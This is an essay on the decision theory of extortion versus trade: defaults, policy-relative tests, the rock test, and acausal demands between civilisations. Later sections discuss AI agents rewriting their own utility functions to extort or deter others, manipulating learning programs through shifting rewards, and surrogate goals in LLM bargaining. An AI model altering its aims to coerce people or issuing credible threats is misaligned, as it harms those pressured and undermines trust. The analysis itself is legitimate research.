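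The test also covers ordinary haggling. Suppose a car dealer would make a profit at 8,000 but vows to accept nothing below 9,000. He is threatening to give up a profitable sale, which is against his own interest. To distinguish the dealer from the baron, we need to choose a baseline outcome and compare it with how well off each leaves the other person.

### Armstrong's game tree

Armstrong later drew a game tree that includes this comparison. The blackmailer first chooses whether to make a threat. If he doesn't, the result is the default (D). If he does, the victim can surrender (S) or resist. If the victim resists, the blackmailer either carries out the threat (C) or withdraws it (W).

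Write B for the value of an outcome to the blackmailer and V for its value to the victim. Armstrong's conditions are as follows, with the baron's numbers:

| Condition | In symbols | Baron and countess |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is the blackmailer's best outcome | B(S) > B(D), B(W) and B(C) | 10 > 0, 0 and −100 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for him than withdrawing it or never making it | B(C) < B(W) and B(C) < B(D) | −100 < 0 |
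| Surrender is worse for the victim than the default | V(S) < V(D) | −10 < 0 |
| The executed threat is worse for the victim than the default | V(C) < V(D) | −100 < 0 |

Armstrong treats V(C) < V(D) as the condition that makes a threat extortion, since people who are trading also threaten to walk away. If the car dealer walks away, his customer has no car, just as if they had never met, so V(C) = V(D) and he isn't extorting her. If the countess resists and the baron carries out his threat, she ends up 100 below the default, and she would much prefer that he couldn't make credible threats.

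In the notation for threats and offers, V(S) is *a*, V(C) is *b* and V(D) is *n*. If the victim prefers surrender to the executed threat, V(S) < V(D) gives Steiner's order for a threat, n > a > b, and V(C) < V(D) follows. The condition V(C) < V(D) therefore adds something only when surrender isn't worse than the default. Suppose the baron gives the countess a ring worth 15 in return for her 10. Paying leaves her 5 better off than the default, so V(S) < V(D) is false. But he is still threatening to expose her if she refuses, so V(C) < V(D) is true and the case still counts as extortion by that condition.

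None of these conditions involves fairness. Armstrong notes that someone can extort fair treatment, and that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default.

### Disputed defaults

The game tree assumes we already know what D is. Armstrong thinks disagreement about what D is is a main reason extortion is so hard to identify in practice.

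In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. The American default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Removing the missiles was a loss relative to the Soviet default, so under that default the demand was extortion. Relative to the American default, removing them only put things back as they were, so V(S) = V(D) and the demand fails one of the conditions for extortion.

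An attack would still have left the Soviets worse off than the American default, so V(C) < V(D) can't settle this case by itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* avoids the problem by separating extortion from retaliation, which responds to the other side's harmful or uncooperative act. But the two governments also disagreed about which of them had acted harmfully. Armstrong adds that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Hardly any threat could then count as extortion, because nothing would leave the victim worse off than nuclear war.

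His next case is a company that wants to cut pay. The union says the default is the company's long-standing policy of paying well. Management says the default is a profitable company, which requires lower pay now that the industry is in decline. Suppose workers earn 100, and management will cut this to 80 unless they give up a week's holiday. Management's proposal is extortion if the default is 100, but an offer if it is 80. If early talks lead both sides to expect about 90, that might become the default for the rest of the negotiation.

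Negotiators can exploit this uncertainty. A diplomat may say that she wants peace but her president is crazy, or that she may not be able to control the army once it arrives. She presents the harm as something that will happen by default and asks for a concession to help her prevent it.

In another case, one trader has food, the other has water, and both will die without a deal. If the default is that both die, no demand can be extortion, even a demand for everything the other owns. That demand is extortion if the default is a trade that keeps them both alive. Armstrong asks whether an outcome that will never realistically happen can be the default. A forecast would probably rule out both traders dying, since neither wants that, but we couldn't use it to work out the fair price of water.

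The last case is a photographer who photographs an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures for a lot of money. This seems to be plain blackmail. But perhaps he was photographing someone else and the couple happened to be in the shot, and he might say he is charging a fee for withholding a picture he would otherwise use. Or perhaps he works near places where affairs happen because he hopes for this extra income.

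Armstrong then supposes that no photographer chooses a location for this reason, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit, so they change jobs. This leaves only the photographers who work where affairs take place. If this one photographer had been unable to sell silence, he might have taken the same picture today. If no photographer had ever been able to sell silence, he would probably have gone out of business and nobody would have photographed the couple. So even Elhauge's question about what would happen if threats were impossible has two answers here, depending on whether we remove only this photographer's threats or every photographer's.

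Armstrong concludes that social norms often create defaults, and that agreeing on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations to it. This helps if the parties have no stake in which one they use. But the union and management would each get a better deal under their own default, so they have to bargain over which default to use first.

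*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default might be what someone would do if they were just maximising their own utility. Oddly, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency would then technically extort help from a pure egoist, since he wouldn't help by default.

### Nesov's doubt

Nesov had already questioned whether decision theory should use defaults at all. He begins with the usual view that a blackmailer leaves you with two options, both worse than the default, while a trader gives you better ones. But once someone has threatened you, the default is no longer possible. You can pay or suffer the consequences, and it isn't clear why a third outcome you can't reach should affect your choice.

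If we ignore the default outcome, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good. A man who doesn't blow up your car would seem to have done you a favor. An agent that can't tell the difference might pay every blackmailer, or might refuse good trades because it mistakes them for blackmail.

Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is what it feels like when your mind advises you not to cooperate. Calling something blackmail would then express the answer to a hard decision problem, rather than identify a property of the situation that you could use to find the answer. The rule "don't respond to blackmail" would rely mostly on intuition, since you have to recognise blackmail before you can apply the rule. He suggests that the default might be the outcome in which people spend fewer resources on influencing each other, but says he doesn't see clearly how to make this precise.

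An obvious reply is that the blackmailer could have left you alone. Nesov answers that you already know he didn't, just as you know the Flying Spaghetti Monster hasn't given you $1,000, and a theory has to explain why only one of these outcomes that didn't happen is relevant. A commenter replies that being known to refuse could have prevented the blackmail but couldn't have made the monster pay you. This reply compares policies instead of using a default.

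Another commenter proposes a default close to Elhauge's. The default is what the other person would do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives. But you could be unresponsive in many ways. You might ignore all demands or hand out $1,000 whatever anyone says, and a blackmailer would treat you differently in each case. The commenter also points out that people could turn their threats into offers by becoming more sadistic, much as Ann could gain by learning to enjoy pressing her button.

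### The countess and the baron

In July 2013 Armstrong returned to the baron and the countess in a comic story, which tries out a definition that mentions no default. The baron blackmails the countess if three things are true:

- He does something that is bad for him in itself.
- It makes sense only if it gets her to do something that benefits him.
- She would prefer that he couldn't do such things.

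This fits the opening scene, where the baron tells an acolyte to publish their love letters unless the countess gives him a priceless vase. (A servant has broken the vase, so the acolyte publishes the letters and embarrasses them both.) Then the countess acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The baron has no use for the right sandal, but he wants to sell it to her at a high price. The definition seems to count almost everything he does next as blackmail. With a default, each step could be either extortion or an offer:

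| What the baron does | Default that makes it extortion | Default that makes it an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rushes to buy the sandal before she can | She buys it from the shop | He already owns it |
| Finds that he owns it and cancels his order to give it to charity | The charity gets it and sells it to her | He keeps his own property |
| After a puppy chews it up, has the god Hephaestus make another, leaving him no time to make one for her | She orders one herself | Hephaestus is busy |
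| Vows to accept no less than 20 silver pieces | He accepts a lower price | She has no sandal |
| Considers giving it to her as a present, but decides not to | She gets it for nothing | She has no sandal |

The new sandal cost him 19.98 pieces, so he would make a profit at 19.99. He backs his vow with one of Ellsberg's forfeits, ordering the acolyte to kill his prized fighting kangaroo if he gets less than 20. He then realises his true costs were at least 200. This makes his price seem more reasonable, but he has already spent the money, and he would still rather sell for anything than keep a sandal he can't use.

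Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, makes the same point with another example. Suppose a man commits to rejecting any offer below £10 for an object that is worth £9 to him and £1,000 to you. Rejecting £9.50 would cost him 50p, and you would rather he hadn't made the commitment. Formally, this looks the same as a threat to publish your letters. If he had paid £500 for the object, his behaviour would seem reasonable, but the formal description wouldn't change.

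Richard Kennaway, a commenter, replies that a blackmailer leaves you worse off than you were before the negotiation, while a seller only gives you another option. He thinks the situation before the negotiation is an objective fact that both sides can see. Armstrong answers that he was hoping for "a difference between threats and offers that didn't involve the disagreement point". Nesov adds that if a landslide was already heading for your house before the negotiation, your situation was going to get worse anyway. So we have to forecast what would have happened next, and decide whether to include the other person's choices in that forecast, as we would the landslide.

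Armstrong tests Kennaway's answer with a man who agrees to make a car for £100. The contract doesn't specify a colour, but black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, so the buyer assumes the car will be black. The maker then commits himself to painting it green unless the buyer pays another £10. Kennaway finds this case easy, because the buyer's assumption was reasonable and the maker is breaking their agreement. But that baseline is legal or moral, because it is what the agreement entitles the buyer to and not just the state of things before they negotiated.

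Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, treats both blackmail and trade as ways of dividing a gain. The object is worth £991 more to the buyer than to the seller, so they have £991 to divide. Keeping the affair secret saves the baron and the countess 100 each, so they have 200 to divide. He suggests that the cases differ because the gain from secrecy has an obvious division, in which the baron keeps quiet for nothing and each of them keeps 100. Such an outcome is sometimes called a Schelling point, meaning one that people can settle on because each expects the other to expect it. The object has no such obvious price.

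Nesov had thought Schelling points were about as confusing as blackmail. He was more satisfied with a comparison to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. On this view, calling a demand blackmail is how it feels to decide to reject an unfair division.

But the baron's demand doesn't look very unfair as a division of the 200. The countess would keep 90, or 45%, which many people would accept if they were sharing money they had just found. The demand seems outrageous only if we assume that 100 was already hers, so that judgment also depends on a default outcome.

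## Defining extortion by comparing policies

Some commenters in these debates stopped relying on default outcomes and asked instead what reputation the target would want. One commenter on Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* wants traders to pick them and threateners to pick someone else.

A comment on *Implicit extortion*, an essay about agents that learn from experience, distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing policies. A demand is extortion if you are worse off when other people expect you to pay than when they don't, and trade if you are better off.

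The essay shows how a good response to a single demand can be a bad policy. In its example, a manipulator asks a target for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack whenever the target doesn't pay. Each attack does $150 of damage and costs the manipulator $500. On any given day, paying $100 is better than losing $150, so causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, usually recommends paying an extorter who is committed to attacking. But the manipulator keeps asking only because the target pays. If the target is a simple learning program that pays nine times in ten and refuses once to see what happens, the manipulator collects $900 over ten requests and spends $500 on one attack, a profit of $400. If the target never paid, he would lose $500 a day.

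Most of the earlier baselines are defined by what would have happened without the demand. In the policy test, the demander can still ask, and only the answer he expects is changed. This helps with the schemer who forgets to ask for money one evening and drums anyway, because he wouldn't have bought the drum kit if he had always expected his neighbour to refuse.

### What the drummers expect

Suppose drummers can tell in advance whether a neighbour would pay. As before, the fee is 50, an evening of noise is as bad as losing 100, and a free quiet evening counts as zero. A neighbour known to pay loses 50 to either drummer. If she is known to refuse, the schemer leaves her alone and she loses nothing, but the enthusiast plays and she loses 100. The schemer's demand is therefore extortion, because she does worse if she is known to pay, while the enthusiast's is trade, because she does better.

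Elhauge's test for contrived threats gives the same result, and so does American contract law in a similar case from Bayern (2015). If a landowner plans to plant trees because he likes them, and his neighbour pays him not to, their contract is enforceable. If the trees are worth nothing to him and he only wants the payment, the contract is made under duress.

The neighbour may not know whether a drummer is a schemer or an enthusiast. Let *p* be the share of schemers among the people who might drum next door. If she refuses to pay anyone, only the enthusiasts drum, and she loses 100(1 − *p*) on average. Paying everyone costs her 50, so paying is better only when *p* is below one half.

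Some schemers may drum even when they expect her to refuse. If a share *q* of them do, she loses 100[(1 − *p*) + *pq*] on average by refusing, and paying is better when (1 − *p*) + *pq* is above one half.

| Schemers (p) | Schemers who drum regardless (q) | Pays everyone | Refuses everyone | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −50 | −100 | pay |
| 0.3 | 0 | −50 | −70 | pay |
| 0.8 | 0 | −50 | −20 | refuse |
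| 0.8 | 0.25 | −50 | −40 | refuse |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −50 | −60 | pay |
| 1 | 0 | −50 | 0 | refuse |

The threshold of one half is the fee divided by the harm. If drummers asked for only 20, paying would be better whenever a refuser would hear drumming on more than a fifth of evenings. The calculation also assumes one drummer per evening. If a reputation for paying attracted a second drummer every evening, paying would cost 100 and would never be better than refusing.

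### Whose policy, and towards which demands

In the second row of the table, the neighbour does better by paying everyone than by refusing everyone. If we treat all drummers' demands as one kind, they all count as trade, even the schemers'. But if the neighbour could recognise schemers and pay only enthusiasts, she would lose 35 on average instead of 50, and the schemers' demands would count as extortion again. So whether a demand counts as extortion depends on which demands she can tell apart, and schemers have a reason to pretend they love drumming.

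The test also depends on whose reputation we consider. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* explains why an extorter might punish someone he knows will refuse. If he has twenty targets, attacking one shows the other nineteen that he carries out his threats. He may even want one of them to resist, since a single attack then gets him full compliance from everyone else.

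Suppose a racketeer asks each of twenty shopkeepers for 50 and does 100 of damage to anyone who refuses. A shopkeeper who is the only known refuser loses 100, so she would be better off with a reputation for paying, and the demand counts as trade under the test. But if all twenty had a reputation for refusing, damaging one shop would not persuade the others to pay, and the racketeer would probably give up. Each shopkeeper would then lose nothing, so the same demand is extortion for the group.

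Armstrong thinks the incentives reverse when many extorters face one target. A government that pays one group of hostage-takers encourages the others, and the hostage-takers have no other targets to impress by carrying out a threat. In the drummer calculation, *q* is probably low for this government and high for a lone shopkeeper.

Ordinary prices are harder to classify. The car dealer who would make a profit at 8,000 has vowed to accept nothing below 9,000. With only one possible customer, he would have sold at 8,000 if he had known before making the vow that she would never pay more. She would be better off with a reputation for never paying more than 8,000, so his demand for the extra 1,000 is extortion, even though his willingness to sell her a car at all is trade.

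If other customers will pay 9,000, the dealer can sell to them, and the stubborn customer goes without. A commenter on Nesov's post uses this to explain why we don't commit ourselves to accepting only extremely favourable terms. But in Berman's example, the old lawnmower has only one buyer, a collector. If the owner knew that the collector would never pay, he would give the mower away, so his request for $100 counts as extortion under the test.

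Another commenter mentions that nineteenth-century railway companies put uncomfortable benches in third class so that people would buy second-class tickets. If passengers had a reputation for never paying more to avoid uncomfortable benches, the companies would have had no reason to install them. Under the policy test, the second-class fare therefore looks at least partly like extortion. The commenter says people strongly dislike this kind of pricing, so perhaps this result is less strange than the one about the lawnmower.

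### Doing no worse than a rock

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, has proposed a similar test. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a forum post, quotes him as saying that a rational agent should "do at least as well for itself as a rock". An agent that does worse could instead behave like a rock.

His example adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma. The two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If either chooses Nuke, both get −100. Each player can read the other's program before choosing.

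One player now plans to defect and threatens to press Nuke unless the other cooperates. The threatened player gets 0 for giving in and −100 for refusing. If the threatened player were a rock that always defects, the threat couldn't change its move, so the threatener would have no reason to make it. He would defect as well, and the rock would get 1. A player who gives in to such threats therefore does worse than the rock.

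The rock does badly at trade, though, because it can't move from both players defecting to both cooperating, which would give it a payoff of 2. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He thinks a player has reason to set up a conditional threat to press Nuke only if it predicts that the other player will respond to it.

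To apply this test, we have to decide what the rock does. In Armstrong's *Semi-open thread: blackmail* (2013), a commenter had already used a rock to classify the case of the car maker who will use expensive green paint unless the buyer pays another £10. If the buyer were a rock, the maker would have no motive to use green paint, so his demand is blackmail. The reply was that defining the rock is like defining the status quo. An automated rock might answer every mention of green paint by offering £10.

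The same thread describes two siblings who want to leave the desert for Olympus, but their mother will die unless somebody stays to shade her. One leaves first, knowing that the other will stay. He would also have left if the other sibling had been a rock, since a rock gives shade too, so this isn't extortion by the rock test. But he would have stayed if he had expected the other sibling to leave regardless. The sibling left behind would therefore have been better off with a reputation for leaving, which makes this extortion by the policy test, even though nobody made a demand aloud.

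*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* raises a different objection. Suppose the threatener also nukes rocks that defect, accepting −100 each time so that his other victims see no advantage in turning themselves into rocks. A victim now gets −100 for behaving like a rock and 0 for giving in. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who accept losses to punish particular ways of making decisions, which may apply to this threatener. But then his advice doesn't cover what victims should do about someone like the racketeer with twenty shops.

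### Unfair splits and deterrence

Another problem is that Yudkowsky recommends some behaviour that looks a lot like making threats. In an ultimatum game over how to split 10, he thinks the responder should reject unfair proposals often enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. If the proposer wants to keep 6, the responder should accept slightly less often than five times out of six. The proposer then averages just under 5, so he would have done better by proposing an equal split.

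When she rejects his proposal, she gives up 4 to take 6 away from him. This makes sense only if proposers expect it and respond. He would have been better off with a reputation for never improving an offer, since she would then have had no reason to reject it. By the policy test, she is extorting him with her rule. But she is also better off with a reputation for rejecting his 6–4 split, so he is extorting her with his proposal.

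We can break the tie by saying that 5 each is fair and that her rule only stops him from taking more than his share. But the fair split is then a baseline that the test doesn't supply, and people may disagree about it. If each player thinks their own fair share is 6, the proposer will offer 4 and the responder will accept slightly less than two-thirds of the time. More than a third of the time, both will get nothing.

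Deterrence causes similar problems for a precommitment test, under which a proposal is extortion if the recipient would have been better off committing in advance to refuse it. Suppose a police negotiator tells a kidnapper that officers will shoot him if he kills his hostage. The kidnapper would have had a stronger position if he had arranged for the hostage to die automatically unless he got his ransom, so the negotiator is an extorter on this test. So is a woman who has always done all the housework and says she will stop unless her flatmate does half. He would have been better off if she had known that he would never help.

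Armstrong accepts that people can extort fair treatment, so he might not mind these results. They are a problem only if we want "extortion" to mean something people shouldn't do, or if we want "never give in to extortion" to be good advice for everyone, including kidnappers, who would kill the hostage if they followed it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat that blurs the distinction. A government in Yudkowsky's fiction avoids the problem by using only penalties it would want to impose even if they deterred nobody. Exiling murderers protects everyone else whether or not it discourages murder. But a speeding fine would be hard to defend this way if collecting it costs more than it raises. The government could say that it fines one driver to influence the others, but the racketeer could also say that he punishes one shopkeeper to influence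 the rest.

### Bandits who would rob you anyway

The policy test also gives odd results for people who don't mind carrying out their threats. Suppose bandits demand half of a farmer's wheat and say they will otherwise kill him and take it all. If they would rather kill him and take everything than leave with nothing, a reputation for refusing doesn't protect him. He is better off if they expect him to hand over half, so the test classifies the robbery as trade. It gives the same result for Nozick's slave, whose owner would beat him whether or not he ever did the task.

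If the bandits are bluffing, the same demand is extortion. So they have a reason to look as bloodthirsty as possible, and the farmer has to judge whether they mean it. This makes "Don't give in to threats" much harder advice to follow, because he first has to find out whether he is facing a threat in the technical sense.

The commenter on Nesov's post who worried about people becoming sadistic to turn their threats into offers also suggests an answer. The sadist wouldn't have changed himself if he had expected his targets not to respond to incentives. A reputation for refusing would have prevented the change, so his demand is still extortion. The same reasoning applies to the landlord who makes cold nights routine so that he can charge for heat, but it doesn't apply to bandits who have always enjoyed violence.

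The test also sometimes differs from ordinary usage. If a tabloid will pay the baron for the countess's letters, a reputation for refusing to buy them doesn't help her, so his demand counts as trade under the test. A commenter in the 2013 thread still calls it blackmail.

### Who commits first

The case for refusing depends on the threatener adapting to the target. But if he will make his demand and carry out his threat no matter what he predicts the target will do, the target does better by adapting to him. Each side would like the other to treat its policy as fixed and adapt to it.

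Suppose an evening of drumming costs the schemer 10 in effort. The table gives his payoff first and his neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour adapts to him | Neighbour refuses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Drummer adapts to her | unsettled | 0, 0 |
| Drummer drums unless paid, regardless | 50, −50 | −10, −100 |

The neighbour can argue that she should refuse whatever the drummer does, because an adaptable drummer will then leave her alone, while he can argue that he should drum whatever she does, because an adaptable neighbour will then pay. If both follow this reasoning, he drums every evening, she never pays, and they get the worst total in the table.

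She might point out that he wouldn't have committed himself if he had predicted her refusal, but he can reply that she wouldn't have committed herself if she had predicted his drumming. Checking who committed first doesn't settle this, because a good enough predictor can respond to a commitment that the other side hasn't yet made. The same problem arises for demands between agents who never communicate.

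The number of people involved may favour one side. Targets who can coordinate have a strong reason to refuse together, as the twenty shopkeepers do. An extorter facing isolated victims has a strong reason to build a reputation. With one extorter and one target, Armstrong finds no best way to behave. He compares this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had no comparable rivals to impress and neither could walk away. With many extorters and many targets, he thinks several patterns could be stable.

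### Using the test to decide

Nesov suspected that calling something blackmail only expresses a decision not to cooperate. The policy test seems to confirm this. If extortion means any demand you would benefit from being known to refuse, then the advice to be known for refusing extortion is true by definition.

To apply the test, the neighbour can estimate how many drummers are schemers, how many of them will drum regardless, and how well they can predict her. But once she has those estimates, she can use them to choose a policy directly, without labelling any demands extortion. The label is probably more useful as a quick way to recognise situations where refusing has usually worked out well.

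An agent may also want a reputation for refusing, yet do better by paying once a demand has arrived. If a schemer wrongly expects the neighbour to pay and will certainly drum if she doesn't, paying saves her 50 that evening. She has an ordinary reason to refuse if future drummers will hear about it. If nobody will ever know, she needs a decision theory on which she should follow the best policy anyway. An agent using updateless decision theory chooses a policy as if it didn't yet know which situation it would face. It usually refuses, because a policy of giving in makes it more likely to face extortion in the first place.

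*Implicit extortion* points out that this works only if the agent notices the link. Suppose someone secretly runs a smear campaign whenever a company changes its product. The company may conclude that customers hate the changes and stop making them. Refusing to give in would be a good policy against the smear campaign but a bad one if customers really hate the changes, and the company may not be able to tell which is happening.

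A manipulator can make this harder by starting with rewards. In the essay's example, he first pays the target $20 every time it sends him $10. Once the target has learned to send the money, he gradually reduces his payments and starts punishing the target for refusing. A simple learning program may never detect that the offer has turned into a threat, because it learns only how much better sending the money is than refusing.

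## Which acausal demands each baseline tells an agent to refuse

Suppose two civilisations are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. The Gardeners want wild planets left alone everywhere, even where they will never see them. The Smiths want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them. The Gardeners work out, just by thinking about the Smiths, that the Smiths will strip a wild planet in their own region unless the Gardeners make paperclips in theirs. The Gardeners therefore face an acausal demand, meaning one made without any communication.

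The example adapts a friendlier one in Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy*, where one civilisation makes paperclips for another, which gives animals happy lives in return. Humans may never face a demand like this. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* thinks acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that the argument for this will no longer apply once people develop advanced AI.

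### Baselines without a message

Most of the earlier baselines don't apply to these civilisations, which have no past dealings to average, no contract and no court. Baldwin compared a sanction with what the target expected just before the attempt to influence him, but here there is no such moment. Going back to before the Gardeners first thought about the Smiths doesn't help, because the Smiths' decision depends on how the Gardeners would respond, not on when the Gardeners start thinking about them. The disagreement point doesn't help either, because it is the outcome of refusing.

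Four candidates remain, and three of them require us to imagine the Smiths differently:

- The Smiths don't exist, which is the comparison Nozick used for unproductive exchanges.
- The Smiths exist but can't gain from demands, which is close to Elhauge's test for contrived threats.
- The Smiths predict that the Gardeners will refuse, as in the policy-relative test.
- Each side keeps what it is owed.

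The last candidate needs a shared morality, which the two civilisations may not have. For now, suppose they agree that each may use its own region for its own projects, but may not damage things there to pressure others, except as punishment for breaking a norm.

### Five demands

Say that losing a wild planet is as bad for the Gardeners as losing 100, and that making the paperclips costs them 30. The Smiths might make any of these demands:

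- **Leverage:** They will strip a planet they have no use for unless the Gardeners make paperclips.
- **Project:** They want the planet's metal and will strip it anyway, but will spare it in return for paperclips.
- **Benefit:** They will turn a barren planet into a wild one, worth 100 to the Gardeners, in return for paperclips.
- **Punishment:** The Gardeners are running copies of other civilisations' people without their consent, which is worth 30 to them. The Smiths will strip a planet unless they stop.
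- **Rewritten aims:** The Smiths once had no wish to strip planets, but changed their own aims so that they enjoy it. They will spare the planet in return for paperclips.

For the benefit, complying gives *a* = 70 and refusing gives *b* = 0. For each of the other demands, *a* = −30 and *b* = −100. The table gives the baseline *n* and the result. A demand is a threat when *b* is below *n*. We suppose the Gardeners refuse threats and accept any offer that leaves them better off than refusing.

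| Demand | Smiths don't exist | Smiths can't gain from demands | Smiths predict refusal | Each keeps what it is owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0, threat | 0, threat | 0, threat | 0, threat |
| Project | 0, threat | −100, offer | −100, offer | −100, offer |
| Benefit | 0, offer | 0, offer | 0, offer | 0, offer |
| Punishment | 0, threat | 0, threat | depends on the audience | −100, offer |
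| Rewritten aims | 0, threat | depends on the date | depends on the date | disputed |

All four baselines give the same results for leverage and for the benefit. They give different results for the project because the planet would be safe if the Smiths didn't exist. But refusing doesn't change whether the Smiths exist. They would mine the planet as they had always planned, and the Gardeners would lose a planet worth 100 to save 30. The non-existence baseline is easy to apply because the Gardeners don't have to know why the Smiths want the planet, but it makes them refuse some good deals.

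The first two baselines don't distinguish punishment from leverage, because the Smiths strip the planet only to influence someone. In the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, one commenter tried to define blackmail by payoffs alone, and another pointed out that this would cover punishing criminals. The reply was that this might not be a problem, or that "blackmail" could mean only threats that social conventions don't legitimise. On the moral baseline, the Gardeners have no right to keep copying people unpunished, so the demand is an offer, like the police officer's demand to the gunman.

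If the Smiths predict refusal, the result depends on who else is predicting them. They have no reason to punish Gardeners who will never change, unless doing so affects others. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes how this could happen without any contact. A powerful agent may want a weaker one to behave in a certain way because a third agent is modelling the weaker one and will act on what it finds. If there is such a third agent, the Smiths might punish even Gardeners who will never change, so that *n* = −100 and the demand is an offer. The result for leverage also depends on who else is watching, and the table assumes that nobody is.

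### Aims rewritten to want the harm

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why an agent might change what it wants. It builds on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an agent could deter attacks by adding a desire for revenge to its aims and revealing this to its opponents. According to the paper, an agent will usually do this only if it expects to do better by its old aims, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its aims.

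An agent can do better by its old aims if it abandons them, because others respond to the change in what it wants. Adopting the new behaviour while keeping the old aims may not bring the same response.

Suppose the Smiths count the effort of stripping a planet as a loss of 10 and value the Gardeners' paperclips at 20. With their original aims, the Smiths would rather leave the planet alone if the Gardeners refuse to hand over the paperclips. So they rewrite their aims to get 15 of enjoyment from stripping it, which outweighs the effort. They will now strip it unless someone gives them the paperclips. By their original aims, the change gains them 20 if the Gardeners give in and loses them 10 if not, so it is worth making only if the chance of the Gardeners giving in is above one in three.

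If the Smiths have their present aims but can't gain from demands, they strip the planet for fun, so *n* = −100 and the demand is an offer, like the project. But if they had never been able to gain from demands, they wouldn't have changed their aims, so *n* = 0 and the demand is a threat. Timing matters in the same way when the Smiths predict refusal. If they had predicted it before changing their aims, they wouldn't have changed them, but if they predict it only afterwards, they still strip the planet.

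The earlier date seems right, as it did for the sadist who changed himself to make his threats look like offers. But it is hard to say how far back to go.

An agent may not have chosen its own aims. Suppose the Smiths leave themselves unchanged and build a successor that enjoys stripping planets. The successor has never changed its own aims, and it would strip the planet even if it couldn't gain from demands. To get *n* = 0, we also have to suppose that its makers had no hope of gaining from them. A taste for revenge might also have evolved because it deterred attackers, without anyone choosing it.

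It is also unclear which changes to undo. Miller and colleagues argue that when small disadvantages are fatal, competing AIs might give up almost all their original aims and converge on ones that favourably influence other agents. Undoing every change of this kind might also remove these agents' reasons for keeping promises and trading. The baseline would then describe agents very different from any that exist.

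The Gardeners also have to guess how the Smiths got their aims. One group of Smiths may always have enjoyed stripping planets, while another acquired the taste in order to collect paperclips. Both groups will now act the same way, and if the Gardeners can't tell them apart, they have the same problem as the neighbour facing schemers and enthusiasts. Refusing both is better than paying 30 only if more than 70% of such agents would have left their aims alone if they had expected refusal. Bargaining rules such as the ROSE value don't help, because they take each side's payoffs as given.

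The moral baseline has a similar problem. The Smiths may not damage planets to put pressure on others, but they may pursue their own projects, and stripping planets is now one of them. If we added a rule against acquiring projects to put pressure on others, the Gardeners might be entitled to an untouched planet from Smiths who acquired the project for that reason, but not from Smiths who had always wanted to strip planets.

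Refusing also has worse consequences if the prospect of refusal didn't stop the Smiths from rewriting their aims. They will go on stripping planets because they like it, whereas an ordinary extorter has no reason to continue once he learns that nobody will give in.

The target can change its aims too. Miller and colleagues introduce their argument with a story in which an AI gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. The AI must decide what counts as blackmail, and so must choose a baseline. A surrogate goal, like the pebble that drew Ann's threats away from Ben, may not require this. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that surrogate goals don't hurt the other side and can be used without assessing the underlying bargaining position. But they must be credible. The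 Gardeners can't show the Smiths their new aims, so the Smiths would have to predict them.

### If the Smiths had predicted otherwise

The third baseline asks what would have happened if the Smiths had predicted refusal. This is harder to make sense of than it looks. Suppose the Gardeners decide by running a fixed algorithm, which outputs "pay" in this situation, and the Smiths have worked this out. For the leverage demand, there are at least three things we could change:

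| What we change | What then happens | Value to the Gardeners |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Gardeners' choice | The Smiths expect payment, the Gardeners refuse, and the planet is stripped | −100 |
| Only the Smiths' prediction | The Smiths leave the planet alone, but the Gardeners make the paperclips anyway | −30 |
| The algorithm's output wherever anyone computes it | The Smiths leave the planet alone and the Gardeners make nothing | 0 |

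Standard causal models provide the first two. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains, to suppose that a variable had a different value, we delete the equation that normally determines it and put in the new value. Only things causally downstream of the variable can change. If a lesion causes people to smoke, for example, forcing someone to smoke doesn't give him the lesion. Similarly, changing the Gardeners' choice doesn't change the Smiths' earlier prediction, so the result is *b*. Changing the prediction doesn't change the Gardeners' choice either, since they can't see the prediction.

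To get *n* = 0, we have to change the choice and the prediction together. In functional decision theory, we do this by working out what would follow if the agent's decision function had a different output. But an algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so if it outputs "pay", supposing that it outputs "refuse" means supposing a mathematical falsehood.

Nesov pressed this point in the discussion of his post, saying that once someone has made a demand, the default in which they made none might be logically impossible as well as false. Anything follows from a contradiction, so he asked why we shouldn't also conclude that the moon is made of cheese. A commenter answered that we should imagine only the smallest change that produces the supposed choice, which wouldn't affect the moon. Nesov replied that we don't know where to make the change, because the agent also appears in other people's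 thoughts and it is unclear whether those should change too. For the Gardeners, the answer determines whether the first or third row of the table applies.

The contradiction may be harmless while the Gardeners are still deciding. They don't yet know what their algorithm will output, so they can consider both possibilities without seeing that one is impossible. Nesov replies that a false mathematical statement is false whether or not anyone knows it. In practice, the Gardeners could compare how the Smiths treat civilisations that refuse with how they treat those that pay. This avoids supposing anything impossible, but it requires enough similar civilisations.

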